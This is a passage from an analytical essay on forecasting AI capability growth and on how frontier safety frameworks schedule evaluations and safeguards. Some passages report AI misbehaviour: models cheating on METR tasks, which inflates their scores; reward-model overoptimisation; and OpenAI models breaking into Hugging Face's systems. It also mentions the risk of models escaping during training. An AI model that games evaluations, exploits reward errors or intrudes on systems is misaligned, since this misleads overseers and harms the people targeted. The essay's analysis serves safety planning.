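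This affects the 89-day figure because leading models crossed the easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025. METR's estimated horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), doubling about every 80 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), doubling about every 113 days. Two pairs of models are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason to treat 89 days as the fast end of the range. Growth then looked faster again. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the lead, and two months later, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, double GPT-5.2's horizon. By then, however, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure horizons that long.

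### Where the measurements run out

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its test includes tasks the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. The 95 per cent interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction in a January note on the measure's limitations. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

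In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

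When a range of task lengths contains few tasks, one or two extra successes can change the estimate a lot. *How to game the METR plot* raised this objection when the range that mattered for leading models held 14 tasks. It added that most of these were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which developers deliberately train their models on. On that view, the chart measures progress where companies are trying hardest, and other work may lag behind. METR has some evidence against the strong form of this view. It looked at nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving and found broadly similar rates of improvement, though the horizons differed widely between areas.

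Models that cheat also make time horizons harder to measure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that METR's June evaluation of the model gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is far outside the reliable range. Even so, the scoring rule alone accounts for a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the 89-day doubling rate.

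METR has since turned to other kinds of test. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, summarised by METR (2026), used five tasks chosen for what they show about AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a tight budget. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest measurements, which include more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker where a task needed judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A forecaster can still extend the trend for work that a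 program can check, but has much less basis for applying the same doubling time to choosing a research direction.

### From a doubling time to an arrival date

If a horizon grows exponentially, the time until it reaches some target is

t = D · log₂(target / current)

where D is the doubling time. Suppose a planner wants to know when models will handle tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 13.9, which is 3.8 doublings.

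| Doubling time | Basis | Days after February 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit since 2024 | 337 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Later readings | 463 | May 2027 |
| 131 days | METR's fit since 2023 | 497 | June 2027 |
| 196.5 days | METR's fit since 2019 | 747 | February 2028 |

This calculation is only an illustration, because a month is ten times longer than anything METR's January tasks can measure reliably, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of fit. A safeguard begun in February 2026 that takes eighteen months to build would be ready in August 2027, which is six months early in the last row of the table and two to seven months late in the others.

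The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 66 hours, the fastest rate would have brought month-long tasks within reach in June 2026. Starting from 5.3 hours, the slowest rate gives October 2028. June 2026 has passed, but METR could not have determined with its January tasks whether any model had reached the target. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by 1.2 doublings, or three and a half months at the fastest rate and nearly eight months at the slowest.

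A planner must also decide how reliable the model has to be. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon was almost eleven times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If that gap stayed the same, requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 would add ten months to the forecast at the fastest rate and about twenty-two at the slowest.

An error in the starting level shifts the forecast by the same number of doublings however distant the target is, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance. The fastest and slowest fits in the table differ by about three and a half months for a target one doubling away, and by more than thirteen months for the working-month target. Trend lines are therefore much more useful for forecasting the next model or two than for forecasting a capability several doublings away, but most safeguards with long preparation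 times would need the longer forecasts.

### A steadier index and a cyber trend that broke

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the shortage of long tasks by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces it, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by fitting them to known results. Epoch can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and add new benchmarks when old ones become too easy. The index began rising faster in 2024 and has risen steadily since. A Russian report on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate of the growth rate as 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's as 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index.

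The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), cites a rule of thumb for converting these points into horizons. Among models that METR has measured, a difference of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points means one every 111 days. Both are close to the four-month doubling time that others read from METR's chart. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the two measures aren't independent. Both rely largely on tasks with checkable answers, so any distortion common to such tasks would affect both.

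Steady growth in public models can also hide a change inside a company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's own index, which includes unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The ECI is also hard to use for safety planning because its points have no meaning outside the index. A planner can define a threshold as a cyberattack that takes an expert two days, but nobody knows what a model scoring 170 could do.

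The UK's AI Security Institute tracks a specific dangerous capability by measuring the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. For a planner who wanted warning of an eightfold increase, the revision cut the expected lead time from two years to about fourteen months. Models tested after the revision exceeded both trends, which shortened the expected lead time further.

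The Institute's estimates were careful and reasonable when it made them. But the trend was based on only a few models, and cyber ability may have benefited more than most other abilities from reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether an attack has worked. Planners could best protect themselves by updating the estimate with every new model and leaving a margin in case the next one exceeded the trend.

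### How earlier forecasts turned out

Professional forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 per cent. It scored 50 per cent, a level they had not expected until 2025. On the MMLU exam they expected 57 per cent, about ten points less than the Chinchilla model achieved. They overestimated progress on robustness, meaning resistance to images altered to fool the model.

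Other forecasters, like Steinhardt's, underestimated AI progress. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) cites many recent benchmarks on which, by January 2025, AI had matched people much sooner than expected, including science questions that take human experts hours. A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 showed the same pattern. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

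The Institute's more recent panels may be making the same error. Experts it surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. No one can check that forecast yet, but the Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

People who expected AI progress to speed up sharply overestimated it in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for an 8-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5 had just come in at a little over two hours. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), commenters compared GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by the AI Futures Project. One of its curves put the 80 per cent horizon at four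 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The scenario also predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of August, when the best model scored about 75.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It judged that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, progress predicted for nine months after the scenario's publication would take about fourteen months, until roughly June 2026. Naam read METR's chart as showing an 80 per cent horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. The estimate is uncertain because it lies near the top of what METR could measure. If it is roughly right, the predicted curve was about five months too early, although it had looked wrong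 by a factor of nine at the end of 2025.

In 2026 even a forecast that extended METR's own trend soon looked too low. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally because the interval was so wide, and the estimate was only weak evidence against her forecast. But if it was right, more than half of the growth she had expected for the year had happened in less than a month.

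Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, having seen the arguments for very fast progress fail in 2025, expected AI to speed up its own development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's November study of Anthropic, which led many forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier, found a speed-up of about two times.

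The MATH forecasters predicted a date three years too late for a target they had named themselves, whereas *AI 2027* was some months too early. These are only two cases, and it is too soon for forecasts with more distant dates to have turned out years too early. But a planner who had relied on the expert median since 2021 would repeatedly have seen models reach a benchmark score before the time set aside to prepare for it. Extending the trend would have been more accurate, though in 2026 this also underestimated the pace of progress.

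### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam's larger argument is that none of these curves describes real work. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at research tasks inside the companies, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Naam calculates from these that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

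Part of the gap comes from differences in who was timed. METR times contractors who are new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the field might finish up to ten times faster. Removing a factor of ten leaves a gap of a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. The benchmark figures are also extrapolations, since they are horizons converted from ECI scores rather than METR's measurements.

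A gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real tasks delays an arrival date by less than its size suggests. Naam concedes that a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. The factor of 33 for OpenAI is five doublings, which would take fifteen months at the 89-day rate, twenty months at four months per doubling, and under three years at METR's long-run rate. The delay is this short only if performance on real tasks grows about as quickly as performance on benchmarks, so the argument depends mainly on the growth rate.

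OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. One can estimate time horizons roughly by fitting METR's S-shaped curve to each month's two figures, placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. The estimated 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

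On these numbers, agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, which supports Naam's opponents, but only slightly more dependable on short ones, which supports Naam's view of reliable performance. The calculation uses only two points per curve, and the 80 per cent figure lies well outside their range, so the exact minutes mean little. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as models improved. If they passed on harder work, the figures understate the progress. The figures also depend on the mix of work, since agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models.

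The success rate a planner should watch depends on the danger. For an attacker who can make many attempts, the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, or an even lower rate, is the better guide. A company that hands its research to agents has to find and repair their failures, so Naam's 80 per cent figure, which has grown more slowly, is more informative for forecasting how soon AI could run that research with little human help.

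## Turning forecasts into evaluation schedules and safeguards

To carry out if-then commitments, AI developers define a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards, and test their models often enough to notice when one is approaching it. The tests include a safety buffer so that they trigger a warning before a model reaches the threshold. The safeguards must be ready by the time of that warning.

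### How the alarm is supposed to work

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had published one. Anthropic (2023) published the first, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would belong at ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could acquire resources and copy itself without help.

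Anthropic described each level as an if-then commitment. If a model reached ASL-3, the company would protect its weights (the files that hold its parameters) well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. The company would also not release the model until expert testers had tried hard to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

A model could pass the threshold between tests, because developers train models in large steps and thorough tests take time. Anthropic therefore aimed to design tests that would trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute a model would need to reach the threshold. It promised to repeat them whenever effective compute had grown fourfold.

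Suppose a model would reach the threshold at 100 units of effective compute, which puts the alarm at about 17. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 16 units, just before it would set off the alarm. The next test, at 64 units, sets off the alarm with 36 units left before the threshold, so training can continue for a while as evaluators examine the result. If Anthropic had waited for sixfold growth, the next test would have come at 96 units, only 4 units before the threshold.

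If the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't, it promised to pause and check whether the test had been too conservative. If it found that the model had already crossed the threshold, staff would immediately lock down the weights and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also added a margin for theft. A model counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring it to that level with extra training that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run, since a thief could easily afford that. Before every run, the company would also forecast internally what the new model could do and how likely it was to reach the next level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and were not binding.

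### The first rules compared

Two competitors soon published their own versions. OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google released the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers Google DeepMind's models, in 2024.

| Policy | Test after effective compute grows | Other occasions for testing | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | Every 3 months | 6-fold |
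| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2-fold | After a major algorithmic breakthrough, and as often as needed | No figure |
| Google, 2024 | 6-fold | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6-fold, or 3 months of fine-tuning |

OpenAI's rule had the shortest interval but was not necessarily the strictest, because it stated no buffer. Without one, frequent tests show only that a model has not crossed the threshold yet. Google's buffer was the same size as its interval, so in the worst case an alarm could come just as a model reached the threshold. Google also described its figures as aims. On paper, only Anthropic's rule left room for the testing itself.

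Anthropic and Google set calendar rules for evaluations to catch progress that effective compute misses, such as gains from reinforcement learning, better tools and better prompts. They counted months because nobody had a good way to express such gains as a multiple of compute.

OpenAI gave forecasts a larger role than the other two. It wrote in its framework that some safeguards, such as hardening the company's security, need "adequate lead time", and promised research on how dangerous capabilities grow with scale. A forecast alone could trigger the rules. If OpenAI expected a model to reach "High", the second-highest of its four risk levels, the stronger security had to be in place by the time it did. In the framework's hypothetical example, staff discover a much better prompting technique, update their scaling estimates, and find that a model still in training will reach the highest level,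 "Critical", in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing the model until the safeguards are ready.

The buffer is the weak point in all of these schemes. To place an alarm at one sixth of the threshold, a developer has to know what a model with a sixth of the effective compute will be able to do. This requires converting compute into performance on a particular task, and forecasts are least reliable at that step. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, which it considered a minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

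The same review found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic responded by extending the calendar interval from three months to six so that evaluators would not have to rush. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the admission about the buffer is more serious, because without a reliable buffer the fourfold interval doesn't guarantee any particular amount of warning.

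### How many months an interval lasts

An interval measured in effective compute becomes shorter in calendar time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of k is

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

where t is in years. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in leading training runs grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these give g = 15. A fourfold step then takes ln(4)/ln(15) = 1.386/2.708 = 0.51 years, or about six months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, g would be 30 and the step would take about five months.

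| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a 2-fold step | Time for a 4-fold step | Time for a 6-fold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30-fold | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 225-fold | 1.5 months | 3.1 months | 4.0 months |

Doubling the growth factor g from 15 to 30 shortens the intervals by only a fifth, because they depend on ln(g), the logarithmic growth rate. Doubling the rate of progress means doubling ln(g), which requires squaring g, from 15 to 225, and halves every interval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to define a doubled rate of progress. In its example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double speed.

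These are industry averages, and a single company's progress is less even. Effective compute can grow several-fold in one training run. In a three-month run at a steady pace, the last fourfold increase happens over the final 68 days, so a developer that tests only finished models could miss the warning completely. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore also required tests during training.

By the same formula, a sixfold buffer gives about eight months' warning at 15-fold yearly growth if a test happens to catch the model just as it reaches the alarm level. In the worst case above, with the alarm at 64 units, only about two months remain. Few developers could build a serious safeguard in that time. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 measures when it published its policy in September 2023. It expected them to be demanding and to become relevant "in the next year or two", and it first activated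 them in May 2025, twenty months after publishing the policy.

That forecast was right, and Anthropic needed it. To get twenty months of warning from a buffer alone, at the same growth rate, the company would have had to set the alarm at about one ninetieth of the threshold, where a model might show no sign of the ability. In an emergency, Anthropic might have finished the safeguard in less than twenty months. Even so, a developer can realistically use this kind of alarm only to decide when to switch a safeguard on, not when to start building it.

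### What the rules require in 2026

All three companies have since moved away from testing at fixed multiples of compute, though Anthropic did so in stages. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a full assessment when a model reached a fourfold gain in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Under the policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

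The version that took effect in July 2026 bases its schedule on the calendar and on model releases. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest internal ones. When it is about to release a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must also analyse that model separately. If it concludes that an internal model significantly raises certain risks, it has 30 days to analyse that model.

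At 15-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises almost fourfold in six months, the longest allowed gap between reports. That is about the same increase as the old interval between tests. At 225-fold growth, it would rise 15-fold in the same six months. A rule based on compute automatically requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, whereas a calendar rule allows more progress between reports unless someone changes it. Anthropic must also analyse significantly more capable models, which partly makes up for this, but Anthropic itself judges which models qualify.

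Google's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Google still sets alerts meant to go off when a model might reach a critical level before its next assessment. It has replaced the sixfold figure with a provision that lets it test more often, or move the alert, if progress is so fast that the buffer no longer seems adequate. This flexibility is sensible because a fixed buffer would go out of date, but outsiders can't check Google's judgment of its own buffer as they could, at least in principle, have checked a sixfold rule.

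OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the last numbered version, ties testing mainly to new and updated releases. It also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting it because OpenAI's models were getting close to the framework's highest level.

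The policies have also become less definite about the safeguards themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each new level before training models at the level below. Its 2025 policy set a second threshold for biological weapons but postponed describing most of the protections for it. The 2026 policy recommends that, at that threshold, the whole industry should be able to keep even well-funded attackers from stealing or misusing its models. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses, and has dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Google notes that it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a critical level, because it can't always tell in advance what will be appropriate. That uncertainty is real, but safeguards first specified at that point will rarely be ready in time.

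Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same tendency across the industry. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and often reserved the right to decide later whether to pause. The scores predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks and measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each point would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that the scores aren't low only because the field is young.

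The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define risk tiers and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also name points during development, set for example by time or training compute, at which they will run lighter tests.

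OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains such tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI says the document focuses on specific regulatory obligations. The duty to estimate dates makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't expect a capability. But companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the public may never see the estimates or learn how accurate they were.

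### Biology and the case for preparing early

Developers have prepared furthest ahead for biological weapons. They fear that a chatbot could give people without specialist training practical advice that they would otherwise need from an expert. In February 2025, OpenAI warned in its safety documentation for the research tool deep research that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. On 18 June, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach the High level and described the safeguards the company was building.

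ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, followed on 17 July. OpenAI treated the system as High although the company had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The safeguards were running at launch. A classifier, a small, fast program trained to recognise certain content, picked out conversations about biology. A second model then checked whether the answers were safe, and OpenAI could ban offending accounts. The public had one month's notice counting from the June announcement, or five months' counting from the February warning.

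Anthropic had taken a similar step on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make such weapons. Although it had not established that the model had done so, its own rule required it to act as though it had. The previous October, Anthropic had published plans for four layers of protection: access controls, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and procedures for finding and closing loopholes.

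On 14 May, eight days before the standard took effect, a revision made its security half slightly easier to meet. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this exemption to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the change minor, and defending against one's own skilled staff is very hard, but so close to the deadline, changing the requirement was also easier than improving security.

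Neither company waited for proof of danger, and in practice safety buffers now usually work this way. Companies act when tests can no longer rule out a danger, rather than when a model reaches a calculated fraction of the threshold, so they don't need a precise scaling law.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that there was good reason to hurry. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With protections on the AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4 per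 cent.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Tests that the Institute ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025. Safeguards scheduled for the experts' median date would have been at least five years late.

The risk estimates deserve less confidence than the finding about timing. Nobody has a track record of forecasting man-made epidemics, and the jump from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent depends on how much a written test reveals about what people can do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues examined that link in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. On the main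 measure, 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In numbers of people, that is about four successes against five, too few to show much in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned beginners into capable virologists. They don't rule out a moderate benefit, and they don't show how much later models help beginners or how much AI helps people who already have some training.

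If the trial is right, the safeguards of 2025 may have prevented little harm in their first months, and the companies may have prepared too early. The safeguards also had drawbacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of the company's main filter and found that it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. Biologists are affected more because more of their legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users. Staff who build biological safeguards also can't work on other dangers at the same time.

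These drawbacks are moderate, and a company can loosen a filter within days if it proves unnecessary. Acting too late would do far more harm if the experts are even roughly right. If their estimates are correct, the fall from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent would avoid at least 1,100 expected deaths a year, or 110 if they overstated the effect tenfold. Part of that benefit would come from DNA screening, which AI companies don't control. On this evidence, the early activation was justified, even though nobody has shown that the models of the time were dangerous.

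### Cybersecurity and the seven-month gap

In cybersecurity, models reached the levels much closer together in time. Under OpenAI's 2023 definitions, a model at the High level could, without human help, develop working attacks on valuable, well-defended targets or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A model at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in any software, or plan and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. OpenAI reworded both definitions in 2025 but kept the two levels.

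In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would prepare as though each new model might reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' success rate on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems, had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. About two months after the announcement, on 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in this area, again as a precaution. The main safeguards were in place by then, as OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and set up automated monitoring. It was also starting a programme to give verified security professionals access to abilities restricted for everyone else.

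OpenAI's preparation for the next level, Critical, was less orderly. On 7 August it disclosed that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached that level. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the evidence about Astra to a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest planned run on hold, and made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 per cent more compute.

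On 1 September, seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes plans to widen access to the model's cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

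The limits on customers were therefore ready at release, but the controls on OpenAI's own use of the model were not ready when the company first saw the danger. OpenAI's framework treats these internal controls as more urgent at the Critical level, where it requires safeguards while a model is still in development. Filters on a public product don't protect against a model that escapes during training or testing. In a hypothetical case OpenAI described in 2023, its forecasters predicted the Critical level six months ahead, and the company stopped work until it was ready. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed the possibility of reaching Critical less than four weeks before it confirmed the level. It may have known earlier, and it did pause, but it was still building some of the protections during the pause.

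At 15-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises 4.9-fold in seven months. A company testing at every fourfold step would have had one scheduled test in that time, or at most two. With a sixfold interval, it might have had none. The true gap between the levels could be longer or shorter than seven months, because OpenAI applied the High level as a precaution and nobody knows exactly when either threshold was crossed. But it was much shorter than the twenty months before Anthropic's biological safeguards came into force. The UK AI Security Institute had already lowered its estimate of the cyber doubling time, which suggested that the gap would shrink.

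When there isn't time to build a new safeguard, a company can still limit who uses the model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to large technology and security companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits and reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

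No formal threshold covered this decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them, and its 2026 policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. The company restricted the model anyway, which shows that good preparation doesn't always require a rule. But a rule would have let defenders know in advance what to expect, and would have made it harder for a company under commercial pressure to decide differently.

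The restricted release gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers could use a similar model. Repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and a patch protects only those who install it. The head start ends when a comparable model becomes available without such limits. At the Institute's revised rate, a competitor whose models were one doubling behind in the length of cyber tasks they could complete would catch up with the April model in under five months. Hospitals and factories that run old software on expensive equipment often need longer than that to install an update.

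## Whether safety methods improve as predictably as capabilities

Developers build filters, monitors and training methods on the models they have, then apply them to successors with different abilities, so a safeguard finished on time may still be too weak. Planning therefore requires forecasting how well safeguards and tests will work on future models, as well as roughly when those models will reach a capability threshold. Researchers have begun to fit scaling laws to safety methods, with good results for some of them.

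### Optimising against an imperfect reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a reward model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people about every answer would take far too long, so the algorithm rewards whatever the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and heavy optimisation leads to answers that score highly because of them. For example, if the reward model has learned that longer answers are usually better, training can produce long answers where short ones would be preferable.

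Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when overoptimisation sets in for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive at that scale, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements and optimised a language model against each one. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

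They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. There the gold reward followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

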